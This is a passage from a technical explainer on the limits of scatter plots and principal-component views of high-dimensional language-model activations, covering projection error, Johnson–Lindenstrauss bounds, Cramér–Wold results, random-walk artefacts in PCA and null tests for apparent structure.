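Real activations also scatter around any smooth shape, probably in all 768 directions. A curve with such scatter is no longer one-dimensional, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In practice, two parts of the curve can be told apart only if the gap between them is wider than the scatter in at least one view.

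### The error in distances

A random view keeps on average 2/d of a squared distance, so multiplying the squared distance on the plot by d/2 gives an estimate that is right on average. With k coordinates, the factor is d/k. The distribution of the share that the view keeps determines how far a single estimate is likely to be from the truth.

By symmetry, projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace is equivalent to projecting a random vector onto a fixed one. To get a random direction, draw d independent numbers from a normal distribution and divide them by the length of the whole list. The share of squared length in the first k coordinates is then the sum of the first k squares divided by the sum of all d squares. *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025), a paper in combinatorics, proves in an appendix that this share has a beta distribution with parameters k/2 and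 (d − k)/2. *Simple, unified analysis of Johnson-Lindenstrauss with applications* (2024) gives the variance of a beta distribution with parameters α and β as

αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1))

Substituting the two parameters gives 2k(d − k)/(d²(d + 2)). The average share is k/d, so dividing the standard deviation by k/d gives the relative error of the estimated squared distance:

√(2(d − k) / (k(d + 2)))

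| Random perpendicular views | Coordinates | Error, d = 768 | Error, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 6 | 57% | 58% |
| 10 | 20 | 31% | 32% |
| 100 | 200 | 9% | 10% |
| d/2 | d | 0% | 0% |

As long as the views cover a small part of the space, the error barely depends on the width. It is close to one divided by the square root of the number of views, so halving the error takes four times as many views.

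An error of 100 per cent makes a single random view unreliable for comparing distances. About one pair in ten appears at less than a tenth of its true squared distance, and about one in seven at more than double. Suppose tokens A and B are twice as far apart as tokens C and D, and the two differences point in unrelated directions. C and D will look farther apart than A and B about 20 per cent of the time in one random view, and about 6 per cent of the time with three views.

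The formula applies only to random views. A plot of principal components usually has smaller errors, but they depend on which components it omits.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

The figures in the table describe a typical pair of points. To trust a whole plot, a researcher would want the distance between every pair to be about right. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) gives a number of dimensions sufficient for this.

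Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016), in *Random projections of random manifolds*, outline the usual argument. For one pair, the probability that a random projection to k coordinates distorts the distance by more than a fraction ε, after rescaling, is at most about 2e^(−kε²/4). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one goes wrong is at most that many times larger. To keep this total below δ, it is enough to have

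k ≥ (8 ln n + 4 ln(2/δ)) / ε²

The number of coordinates the lemma requires grows with the logarithm of the number of points and doesn't depend on the width d. The lemma is therefore very useful for compressing data with millions of coordinates, but it is much less helpful for planar views of activations. The scikit-learn function *sklearn.random_projection.johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim* gives 7,894 coordinates for keeping the distances between 10,000 points within 10 per cent of their original values. That is 3,947 views, whereas 2,048 perpendicular views recover a 4,096-dimensional activation exactly. For a million points and a tolerance of 50 per cent, the function gives 663 coordinates, or 332 views, only slightly fewer than the 384 that recover a GPT-2 small activation exactly.

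Other methods can't improve much on this in general. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, showed that for almost the whole useful range of ε, some sets of points need a number of dimensions proportional to (log n)/ε², even if the map is nonlinear. Jain has since settled the remaining cases, proving that the smallest number of dimensions that suffices is, up to a constant factor, the least of d, n − 1 and log(2 + ε²n)/ε². A linear map chosen to suit the particular points achieves this. It saves the most dimensions over a random projection when ε is very small, and hardly any at the loose tolerances of a plot.

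These limits apply to the worst sets of points, and smooth manifolds are easier, because neighbouring points suffer similar distortions. Lahiri and colleagues generated random curved manifolds in 200 to 20,000 dimensions, projected them at random, and found that the number of coordinates needed to keep every distance within a fraction ε, 95 per cent of the time, was roughly

(1.2 ln V + 2.5m) / ε²

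Here V measures the size of the manifold in units of the distance over which it bends appreciably. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, a curve about ten units long needs about 132 coordinates, or 66 views, and a surface ten units long and ten wide needs about 132 views. Keeping the points distinct takes only two views for the curve and three for the surface.

### What a person can see

All these counts concern what a computer can calculate from the coordinates. A person looking at the linked views may still not see the shape, even when the views determine it completely.

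The closed curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) and the torus (cos s, sin s, cos t, sin t), where s and t vary independently, are different shapes in four dimensions. If the first two coordinates are plotted in one plane and the last two in another, each shape appears as a circle in both plots. A computer with labels matching the points across the plots can recover every point of both shapes exactly, but a person looking at the plots can't tell the curve from the surface.

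Colour can make the links visible. Suppose the researcher colours each dot by its angle in the first plot and gives it the same colour in the second. For the curve, each place on the second circle has just two colours, from opposite sides of the colour wheel, and they change smoothly around the circle. For the torus, every place on the second circle has dots of all colours. In interactive plots, the viewer can instead select a group of dots in one view, and the computer highlights the same tokens in the others.

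Both methods work well for two or three plots. Looking at 2,048 plots for ten seconds each would take almost six hours, and the viewer would still have to combine them mentally. Colour can track one or two quantities across views, which is enough for this torus but not for a manifold with 20 independent directions.

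## What views can determine when points are not tracked

A published scatter plot usually shows dots without the list of tokens behind them. A reader with two such plots can't tell which dots represent the same token, so each plot shows only a distribution, meaning the share of the dots in each part of the plane. With tracked points, 384 perpendicular views recover every activation in GPT-2 small. Without tracking, the number of views needed depends on what the reader already knows about the shape of the cloud, and for some clouds no finite number is enough.

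### All the projections together

If two distributions have the same projection onto every line through the origin, they are the same distribution. Cramér and Wold proved this in 1936. Bélisle, Massé and Ransford (1997), in *When is a probability measure determined by infinitely many projections?*, derive it from the characteristic function, which describes a distribution through waves. For each vector t, the function takes an average over all the points x:

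φ(t) = average of cos(t·x) + i sin(t·x)

The wave travels in the direction of t, and its crests are closer together when t is longer. For a given t, t·x depends only on how far x extends in the direction of t, so the projection of the distribution onto a line through the origin determines φ at every t along that line. Every t lies on such a line, so the projections onto all these lines determine φ everywhere, which determines the distribution.

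A planar view gives φ on one plane in the same way. *On projections of probability distributions* (Rényi, 1952) extended the theorem to any family of lines, planes or larger subspaces that together cover the space. In three or more dimensions, a finite number of planes can't cover the space, so φ remains unknown at almost every t.

The unknown values often allow more than one distribution. Heppes (1956), in *On the determination of probability distributions of more dimensions by their projections*, proved that if a distribution in the plane has a density that is positive throughout some disc, no finite set of projections onto lines determines it.

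Finitely many views cannot determine the density, because some of it can be moved without changing any of them. Suppose there are two views, one along the x axis and the other along the y axis. Inside the disc, some density is moved between four small patches at the corners of a square whose sides are parallel to the axes, from one pair of opposite corners to the other. Every line of sight through a patch that gained density also passes through a patch that lost the same amount, so neither view changes. Adding a copy of this pattern, shifted along a third line of sight and with its gains and losses swapped, keeps a third view unchanged too. Each further view doubles the number of patches, but they can always be made small and close enough to fit in the disc. The same construction works for any finite set of planar views of a smooth density in 768 dimensions.

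### A known number of points

A finite number of projections can determine a real data set because the set has a finite number of points. Rényi showed that projections onto any n + 1 different lines determine a distribution of n points in the plane, and credited the proof to Hajós.

To see why, suppose a second distribution has the same n + 1 projections but has a dot at a place q where the first has none. Because the projections match, the first distribution must have a dot on the line of sight through q in each view. These n + 1 lines meet only at q, so the first distribution would need n + 1 different dots, but it has only n. A similar count rules out two distributions that have dots in the same places but different shares of the data there.

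The guarantee fails with only n lines. For example, alternate corners of a regular hexagon form two different triangles. Three lines through the hexagon's centre are each perpendicular to a pair of opposite sides. On each of these lines, both triangles project to the same three dots, one at the centre and one at an equal distance on either side, but any fourth line distinguishes them.

Heppes extended the result to higher dimensions, on the condition that no line is perpendicular to two of the views. Planar views can't meet this condition in more than four dimensions, because some line is always perpendicular to both planes. In GPT-2 small, the directions perpendicular to a plane form a 766-dimensional space, and any two such spaces overlap in at least 764 dimensions.

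The counting argument can still work with more views. Suppose there are 383n + 1 planes, and any 384 of them span the space. If q has the same image as one of the n points in every view, even if the matching point differs between views, then at least one of those points must match q in at least 384 views and is therefore the same point as q. For the 131,072 activations that Ning and colleagues recorded at each place in GPT-2, this guarantee requires about 50 million plots.

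That number covers every possible set of points. For one particular set, 385 planes chosen at random are almost certain to be enough, provided the readings are exact. The first 384 views leave a finite number of candidate sets, one for each way of matching the dots between views, and every wrong candidate would almost certainly look different from the true set in the extra view. But there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to match 50 dots between just two views. Ruling out so many candidates requires readings with far more decimal places than a plot or an ordinary computer calculation provides. In practice, a large cloud of untracked points is as ambiguous as a continuous density.

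### A known family of shapes

Knowing the general shape of the cloud can reduce the problem to a finite one. An elliptical distribution is a spherically symmetric distribution that has been stretched and shifted. The Gaussian, or normal, distribution is the best-known example.

*A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2022) proves that projections onto (d² + d)/2 suitable lines distinguish any two elliptical distributions in d dimensions, and that no smaller set of lines distinguishes every pair. The number comes from the covariance matrix Σ, which has (d² + d)/2 independent entries. The variance along a unit vector x is xᵀΣx, so each line gives one equation for those entries. The lines are suitable if these equations determine every entry.

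For GPT-2 small, this means 295,296 lines. Each two-dimensional plot provides three equations, one for the variance along each axis and one for the covariance between them. Recovering even an elliptical cloud therefore takes at least 98,432 plots when points are not tracked.

Data with clusters needs a more flexible family. In *A Cramér-Wold theorem for mixtures* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2024), the same mathematicians consider clouds made of m Gaussians. They proved that

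(2m − 1)(d² + d − 2)/2 + 1

suitable lines are enough to distinguish two such mixtures, and that lines chosen at random are suitable with probability one. Ten Gaussians in 768 dimensions require up to 5,610,606 lines.

Other families of distributions can be determined from very few views. According to a theorem of Gröchenig and Jaming that Fraiman and colleagues describe, two generic views determine a distribution on the surface of a sphere if each view has one dimension fewer than the space. For example, two flat views of a globe at a generic angle to each other would determine the distribution of its towns, even if each view superimposed the near and far sides. Activations scaled to length one also lie on a sphere, but in GPT-2 small each view would need 767 dimensions.

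All these guarantees assume that the true distribution belongs to the family, which a reader can't confirm from the views. Fraiman and colleagues cite constructions showing that, for any finite set of views, a non-Gaussian distribution can have exactly the same projections as a Gaussian, even if each view omits only one dimension. A few views are enough only when the reader knows the kind of shape beforehand. Someone reading a technical drawing knows that a machine part is a bounded solid with distinct edges, but a researcher plotting a cloud of activations is often trying to find out what kind of shape it has.

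### The scatterplot matrix

A scatterplot matrix, a grid that plots every coordinate against every other, is a standard way to look at data with a few coordinates. For GPT-2 small, it would have to cover 294,528 pairs of coordinates.

If a cloud is elliptical, the grid of plots determines its distribution completely. Fraiman and colleagues show that projections onto the coordinate axes and the diagonals halfway between each pair of axes are enough to do this, and all of these lines lie in the planes of the grid.

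For other clouds, the grid shows how each pair of coordinates varies together but can miss a dependence among three. Suppose one cloud uniformly fills the four even cubes and another uniformly fills the four odd cubes. In each cloud, whether the third coordinate is in its lower or upper half depends entirely on the other two, but all three pairwise plots of both clouds show the same evenly filled square. A uniformly filled block of all eight cubes, in which the three coordinates are independent, would produce the same plots.

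The difficulty remains even when a plot shows more coordinates at a time. One example is the set of corners of a 768-dimensional cube whose coordinates, all 0 or 1, add up to an even number. Any 767 of the coordinates behave like independent coin tosses, but together they determine the last one. A plot of 767 or fewer of the original coordinates therefore can't show the pattern. A projection onto the direction in which all the coordinates increase equally does show it, because the sums are all even and every second position is empty.

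The grid misses this direction because it contains only views along the coordinate axes. Random directions would remove that restriction, but random views have a more general weakness.

### Why most views look alike

Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, under two conditions:

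- Nearly all the points have about the same squared length, σ²d.
- Nearly all pairs of points are close to perpendicular, meaning that xᵢ·xⱼ is small compared with d.

As the number of points and the number of dimensions grow, the projection onto a random direction then approaches a Gaussian with variance σ². A typical planar view becomes a round blob, densest in the middle.

The projection of a single point onto a random direction is nearly Gaussian, with a variance equal to the point's squared length divided by d, the number of dimensions in the full space. Points of the same length therefore have the same variance, and perpendicular points have nearly independent positions in the view. When both conditions hold, the dots in one random view resemble independent draws from a single Gaussian, however the points are otherwise arranged in the full space. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional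 Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, proved that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also warn against concluding that data are Gaussian because several projections look Gaussian.

The simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle or a tetrahedron, is an extreme example. From a random angle, a tetrahedron's corners still form a clear triangular or four-sided outline. In 1,000 dimensions, a simplex has 1,001 corners, all equally far apart. *A Concentration Theorem for Projections* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma, 2012) plots a random planar view of these corners beside 1,001 dots drawn from a Gaussian. Both plots are round blobs, and the paper asks readers to tell which is which.

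The same loss can hide clusters, a more familiar kind of structure. Suppose two Gaussian clusters each have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 6 units apart. In three dimensions, a random planar view typically shows the centres about 4.9 units apart, and the clusters are still obvious. In 768 dimensions, it typically shows them about 0.3 units apart, and the clusters merge into one blob. A view parallel to the line between the centres would still show the full 6 units.

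Only special viewpoints show the structure of high-dimensional data, whereas a typical view of a solid is informative unless one feature happens to hide another or edges line up by coincidence.

### How strong the effect is at real widths

Diaconis and Freedman's theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't show how close a view is to Gaussian when d is 768. Elizabeth Meckes worked out bounds for a fixed number of points and dimensions. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) covers single directions, and *Approximation of projections of random vectors* (2009) covers planes and higher-dimensional views. She measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2.

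Her bounds depend on how much the squared lengths vary and on B, the largest variance along any direction. The probability that a random view's distance from Gaussian differs from the average distance by more than ε is at most

√(π/2) × e^(−dε²/(32B))

once ε is greater than 2π√(B/d). If the variance is 1 in every direction, no more than 0.3 per cent of planes in 768 dimensions differ from the average by over 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, the figure is about two in a hundred trillion. Someone who hopes to come across an unusual view by trying random ones could wait a very long time.

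The bound on the average distance itself is much weaker. For planar views, its main term shrinks only as the eleventh root of d, so halving it takes 2,048 times as many dimensions. *Projections of probability distributions* (Meckes, 2011) improved this to about the fifth root, apart from a logarithmic factor. Neither bound guarantees much for a 768-dimensional layer, but the simplex suggests that the effect is already strong at that width, at least for data that meet the conditions.

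The 2011 paper also shows how many coordinates a view can have before it typically stops looking Gaussian. The limit is

2 ln d / ln ln d

and with no further assumptions about the data, it can't be raised. The result is about very large d, so substituting a particular width gives only a rough guide: about 7 coordinates for a width of 768 and 8 for 4,096. Planar views are well below the limit.

### When a random view does show structure

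If the squared lengths vary, most views show a mixture of Gaussians with the same centre and different spreads, which can look like a dense core in a wide halo. Dasgupta and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Such a view contains information about how far the points lie from the origin, but very little about their directions. For example, the extremely long activations that Ning and colleagues found at the first position of a text would appear as outliers in most views.

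The near-perpendicular condition can also fail. Dümbgen and Zerial show that, for independent coordinates, it fails if the average activation is far from the origin or if one coordinate has a fixed share of the total variance. Centring the data fixes the first problem. The second helps someone looking for structure, because a dominant direction contributes noticeably to almost every view, which makes the shape of the data along it visible.

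The direction has to be very dominant, though. For the two clusters in 768 dimensions to appear 6 units apart in a typical random view, their centres would have to be about 118 units apart in the full space, and the direction joining them would account for about 82 per cent of the total variance. Dasgupta and colleagues also note that well-separated clusters usually stay apart under random projection. A typical view then shows two blobs, and their theorem is more useful for describing each cluster separately.

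Finding weaker structure requires a deliberate search. Dasgupta and colleagues took one category from each of three data sets: images of the handwritten digit 1, word counts of news articles about Canada, and recordings of the speech sound "s". Typical random views looked like mixtures of Gaussians, but plots of the first two principal components suggested other shapes. Researchers can choose views by variance, as PCA does, watch a tour that moves through many views, or use projection pursuit, in which a computer searches for the view that looks least Gaussian.

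### The risk of searching

A search can also find patterns in pure noise, and the risk depends on the ratio of points to dimensions. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) explains that if the number of points grows much faster than the number of dimensions, every low-dimensional view of Gaussian data looks Gaussian. A clearly non-Gaussian view is then evidence of real structure. When the two numbers are comparable, some views of pure noise are non-Gaussian. The paper studies which of these views an efficient algorithm can find, since some may be computationally hard to locate.

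At the other extreme, when there are far more dimensions than points, Pires and Branco proved that some view can match almost any arrangement of dots. *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019) presents a related theorem of Bickel, Kur and Nadler as encouraging, because it means that some view separates different types of cell. But some view would also show convincing clusters if all the cells were of one type.

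The GPT-2 recordings have about 171 points for each dimension. Dümbgen and Zerial bound how far the share of dots on one side of a straight line across a plot can differ from the share expected under the true distribution. The largest difference over all such lines is at most of order √(2/n) in a typical planar view and √(d/n) in the worst view that a search could find. For 131,072 independent points in 768 dimensions, these bounds are about 0.4 per cent and 8 per cent of the dots, up to constant factors. A departure from Gaussian that would be remarkable in a view chosen in advance could therefore be ordinary noise in a view found by searching. Tokens from the same passage aren't independent, so the real allowance for noise should be larger.

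## Principal-component views and the shapes they create

PCA searches for the directions with the most variance. Because it doesn't use labels, it can't favour a split that a researcher hopes to see. But it can turn a sequence of random changes into a smooth curve, and plots of further components then show more smooth curves for the same reason.

### Why a random walk looks purposeful

In a random walk, each point is the previous point plus a random step:

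xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

The walk's steps are independent and have no preferred direction. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out how such a walk looks after PCA when the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps.

The proof uses matrix algebra, but the result also has a geometric explanation. Random steps in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. Suppose T steps are exactly perpendicular and have length one. Two points m steps apart are then √m apart in a straight line, by Pythagoras' theorem, whichever directions the steps took. This fixes every distance in the walk, so all such walks have the same shape, and PCA gives the same plot for all of them, apart from reflections.

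Now project the walk onto a single direction. Each step moves the walk some amount along it. Because the steps are perpendicular, some direction matches any list of amounts whose squares add up to one. The first component is the direction that spreads the points out most. Steps that cancelled each other would reduce the spread, so all the steps go the same way. The middle steps are the largest, because a step in the middle moves half the points away from the other half, while the last step moves only one point away from the rest. Along the second component, the walk goes one way in the first half and comes back in the second. In general, the position on component k after t steps is roughly proportional to

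cos(πkt/T)

The first component follows cos θ and the second follows cos 2θ, where θ = πt/T runs from 0 to 180 degrees. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of the first against the second is a parabola. The walk starts at one end of the parabola, reaches the vertex exactly halfway through, and finishes at the other end.

Other pairs of components also give neat curves. PC1 against PC3 is an S-shaped cubic, PC1 against PC4 looks like a W, and PC2 against PC3 is a loop with two tails. PC2 against PC4 is another parabola, which the walk follows once in each direction. All of these are Lissajous curves, the paths of a point that swings horizontally and vertically at different frequencies. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the plots closely matched the formula. Because all four plots follow from one formula that applies to random walks,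 they should not be counted as four pieces of evidence for an orderly process.

### Variance shares and training runs

The variance along component k is proportional to 1/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the component's share of the variance is

6/(π²k²)

The first three components carry about 61, 15 and 7 per cent of the variance. The first two together carry 76 per cent, and the first twelve 95 per cent. Every step of the path goes in a new direction, but a reader who saw only these figures would conclude that the path was nearly flat.

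Researchers often use principal components to plot the training of a neural network, with the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the original coordinates and one dot for each training step. Some noticed that most of the variance lay in the first two components. This is weak evidence that training follows a low-dimensional path, because the same is true of a random walk.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also tested ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. They recorded 1,500 consecutive steps from the middle of training, after a random projection to 30,000 coordinates. The plots looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except for extra variance along the first component, which suggests a steady drift. Yet the network was learning, and it finished with 71 per cent accuracy on images it hadn't trained on. A parabola can't show whether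 a process is random, because it appears in both cases.

The effect depends on steps accumulating. If a force pulls each point back towards a centre by a fraction α of its distance, the influence of earlier steps gradually fades. With α = 0.0001, the curves from 1,000 steps are almost the same as those without the pull. With α = 0.1, they are unrecognisable.

### Plots from layer to layer

In GPT-2 and most other language models, each block of layers adds its output to the activation it receives instead of replacing it. A token's activations therefore form a walk, with each block's output as one step. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, so the walk has 13 points in a 768-dimensional space, which has far more dimensions than the walk has steps.

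Suppose the 12 updates are equally long and perpendicular to one another, so that each block writes in its own direction. PCA then places the 13 dots on a parabola, with 61 per cent of the variance in the first component and 16 per cent in the second. A reader could easily mistake the first component for a property that builds up with depth, and the second for a process that peaks in the middle layers and then fades.

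Real updates vary in length and aren't exactly perpendicular, so real plots will differ somewhat from this parabola. Those differences could be informative, but a researcher should expect a smooth arch from the first layer to the last even if the layers are unrelated.

### Phantom oscillations

PCA can find wave-shaped components in data with no oscillations, such as random walks. Shinn (2023) called these components "phantom oscillations." In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that the waves appear whenever data change smoothly over time or space.

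The principal components are waves because of a symmetry in the covariance matrix. If the covariance between the values at two times depends only on how far apart the times are, shifting the whole record by one time step leaves the matrix unchanged, ignoring the ends of the record. Waves fit this symmetry because shifting a wave changes only its phase, so the matrix's eigenvectors are waves. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar result for physical systems on a regular grid. If the data are smooth, slow waves have the most variance and are the first components.

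Small differences in timing can also create extra components. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example with brain cells that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t). Cell i scales the signal by aᵢ and shifts it in time by a small amount τᵢ:

yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The shifts cause PCA to find a second component in data that would otherwise have only one. This component is shaped like z′, the slope of the bell curve, which rises and then falls below zero. In real recordings from a memory task, the second and third components looked like the first and second derivatives of the leading one. According to the paper, these are likely artefacts, because the experimenters had pooled cells from sessions with slightly different timing.

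In a typical phantom oscillation, each component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) uses this pattern to defend its plots of the vectors that a network trained on nuclear physics learned for different numbers of protons. The first two components separate even numbers from odd ones, which is good evidence against a phantom oscillation. An even-odd pattern reverses at every step, so it has the highest possible frequency, and smoothness alone would put it last. Networks of this kind also usually start with an unrelated random vector for each number, so any smoothness in numerical order must come from training, whereas layers and training steps have an order built in from the start.

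A principal component may not identify the shape of the data, even if it isn't a phantom. Dyer and Kording show three data sets with the same principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

### When a turning point is real

Some parabolas in principal-component plots reflect real events. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) relied on a turning point in such a plot, but only after checking it against another measurement.

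Researchers trained small networks, similar in design to language models, to predict a number y from a list of eight numbers x, given earlier examples of the same rule in the input. Each network trained on a fixed set of rules, and the size of this set varied between networks. A network can memorise its set or learn ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for new rules. With an intermediate number of rules, such as 128, the networks first moved towards ridge regression and later towards memorisation.

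The researchers recorded each network's predictions at 2,203 points in training and ran PCA on all the networks together. The first two components explained 27.5 per cent of the variance. On the plot, the paths of the intermediate networks bent towards the position of ridge regression before turning away.

This could have been an ordinary Lissajous curve, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. They considered the turn meaningful because the second component turned when the networks' error on new rules reached its lowest point before rising again. This happened at about step 2,600 of 150,000 for a network with 16 rules and step 14,700 for one with 128. They also measured the distance from each network's predictions to those of ridge regression. Like the error, this distance doesn't depend on the choice of view, because it uses all the predictions and not just the two plotted components.

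The timing of the turn alone would have been weaker evidence. A walk with equal steps turns halfway through, but training often speeds up and slows down. When it does, the first component tends to follow the network's progress rather than the step count, and the second turns near the middle of that progress. The turn can therefore mark a real intermediate stage, even though some turn would have appeared anyway.

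The curves also looked quite different when the researchers spaced the checkpoints evenly rather than concentrating them early in training. Such a plot is hard to interpret unless the researcher states how the checkpoints were spaced.

### Circles and mixed pairs in modular addition

Even when the components represent real structure, plotting the wrong two together can hide it. Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face: with a modulus of 91, 90 + 3 = 2. Networks that learn this task often represent each number n as a point on several circles at once. The circle of frequency f has the coordinates

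(cos(2πfn/91), sin(2πfn/91))

so the point goes round f times as n runs from 0 to 91.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, applied PCA to the vectors that one network had learned for its inputs. They then used a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each frequency contributes to a signal, to find the frequency of each component:

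| Components | Frequency of both | Plotted together |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 and PC2 | 35 | Circle |
| PC3 and PC4 | 8 | Circle |
| PC5 and PC6 | 25 | Circle |

Pairs with different frequencies, such as PC1 and PC3, gave Lissajous curves. An earlier study of modular addition had found similar non-circular plots and left them as an open problem. According to McCracken and colleagues, each one plots a coordinate from one circle against a coordinate from another. The curves accurately show where the points fall in those two directions, but their shape comes from the pairing and isn't a separate structure in the network.

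A correct pair can still hide differences between numbers. Because 35 and 91 are both multiples of 7, the PC1–PC2 circle has only 13 separate positions, each shared by seven numbers. For example, 0 and 13 share a position because they are exactly five turns apart, but on the PC3–PC4 circle they are a seventh of a turn apart. *BRo-JEPA* (2026) reports a similar case in a network that represents steps between digits as rotations. Its PCA plot puts 0 close to 5 and 1 close to 6, although these digits remain distinct in the full space.

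PCA pairs the components correctly only if the circles have different amounts of variance. Stanford's *PCA III* lecture notes point out that the directions become ambiguous when components have equal variance. This is harmless for a single circle, because any two perpendicular directions in its plane show the same circle. But if two circles have equal variance, PCA can mix them, which may leave no pair of components that shows a circle.

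*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) applied PCA to groups of neurons with the same frequency. In three types of network, the first two components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the points formed a disc. In a fourth, four components explained about 25 per cent each, and the points formed a torus with one circle for each of the two numbers being added. Because these four components explain nearly equal shares of the variance, small chance differences in the data can determine whether a plot of PC1 against PC2 shows a circle or a filled square.

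### Views chosen with labels

Pires and Branco's theorem implies that, with few enough points, some view separates any two labelled groups. For labels alone, a short argument shows why. Give each activation xᵢ a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and look for a direction w and a number b such that

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i

This is a set of n equations with d + 1 unknowns. If the points are in general position and d is at least n − 1, the equations are independent and have a solution. Along w, every point labelled +1 then lands on one spot and every point labelled −1 lands on another, whatever the labels mean. In two dimensions, for example, a line can separate any labelling of three points that aren't in a row, but it can't separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

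Perfect separation remains likely well beyond this limit, which is 769 activations for GPT-2 small. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that a flat boundary can separate the groups in exactly half of all labellings of 1,538 points in general position in 768 dimensions. That share is close to 100% with 1,200 points and close to zero with 2,300.

Additional views don't help if the researcher uses the same labels to choose them. For 200 activations from GPT-2 small, labeled as two groups, more than 500 mutually perpendicular directions each separate the groups perfectly. A researcher could therefore produce many plots that seem to confirm each other, even if the labels were random.

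Looking through PCA plots for a good split is a milder form of the same search. The first 50 components give 1,225 pairs, each of which can be plotted. If one plot in 20 shows a convincing difference by chance, about 60 of the 1,225 plots will show one.

The remedy is to choose the view using some of the data and then plot data that wasn't used to choose it. If the labels are random, a boundary fitted to the first set should classify only about half of the second set correctly. With 100 new activations in two equal groups, it would classify 60 or more correctly by chance about 3 per cent of the time, so a score of 90 is strong evidence of a real difference. All tokens from one passage must go into the same set, because otherwise the boundary could score well by relying on features specific to that passage. The researcher must also choose the layer and the type of plot before looking at the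 second set.

A successful held-out test shows that the groups differ, but they may not differ in the way the labels describe. If the true statements are longer than the false ones in both sets, a view that separates statements only by length will pass.

### Null tests

Another way to check a view is to make the same plot from artificial data that lack the supposed structure. The result depends on which other properties of the real data the artificial data keep.

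The simplest method is to shuffle each coordinate separately across the points, which keeps each coordinate's values but removes any correlation between coordinates. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a paper on simulated nerve cells, used a permutation test with 10,000 repetitions to assess the variance its components explained. The p-value was the fraction of repetitions in which the share of variance explained was larger than in the real data. Parallel analysis, which the online statistics resource SOCR lists among ways to choose the number of components, similarly keeps components whose variance exceeds what would be expected from unstructured data.

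Shuffling coordinates can rule out the possibility that a large component is an accident of sampling unrelated coordinates, but not that it comes from a random walk. For a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the first component carries 61 per cent of the variance, whereas the first component of the shuffled data would carry about 0.2 per cent. The gap is this large because shuffling destroys the walk's smoothness. Economists face a related problem with quantities that carry over from one period to the next. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020), in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, warn that such data can produce false relationships in PCA.

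A null test for ordered data has to preserve accumulation, meaning that each point is the previous point plus an update. For a layer-by-layer plot, a researcher can keep the length of each update, randomize its direction, sum the updates again and rerun PCA. If the real curve looks like the simulated ones, accumulation is enough to explain it. Shuffling the real updates tests the narrower claim that layer order matters. If the curve keeps its shape after shuffling, its turning point isn't evidence about what the middle layers do.

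Clouds of points without an order can be compared with simulated Gaussian data. The Stanford notes discuss a test that uses the largest eigenvalue to check whether the variance is equal in every direction. Sampling alone makes this eigenvalue large. With 1,000 points in 768 dimensions, the first component of pure noise has about 3.5 times the average variance. But showing that a cloud is longer in one direction reveals little about its shape. A stricter comparison uses Gaussian data with the same covariance matrix as the real data. This simulated data reproduces the principal components and their shares of the variance, so clusters or rings that appear only in the real data need some other explanation.

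This stricter comparison helps with a disputed case in biology. *Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) re-examines nine measurements from each of 88 fossil teeth. The first two components explain about 94 per cent of the variance, and their plot seems to show some clustering. Marchetti argues that the teeth form a ring instead. The main evidence comes from methods that use cosine distance, which compares the directions of two points from the centre and ignores how far out they are. But ignoring that distance puts the points of any nearly flat cloud close to a circle. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance would probably give a ring too, so this evidence doesn't establish that the teeth form one. Marchetti is right, though, that a high share of variance doesn't show whether the apparent clusters are real.

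For views chosen with labels, the corresponding test is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search, including the choice of layer and components. If the shuffled labels separate as well as the real ones, the split is not evidence of a difference. This always happens in a search for a separating direction when d is at least n − 1, because every labelling can then be separated perfectly.

SOCR also mentions cross-validated reconstruction, in which the researcher finds components from part of the data and measures how well they reproduce the rest. This can rule out components that fit only one sample, but the result depends on how the researcher splits the data. If the held-out points are every second step of a random walk, the components reproduce them well because each held-out point lies close to its neighbours. If the held-out data are a separate walk in 10,000 dimensions, the first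 two components capture only about 0.02 per cent of its variance. A proper test needs new passages for activations, and a network trained from a different random start for training runs.

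## Curved structures found in language models through several views

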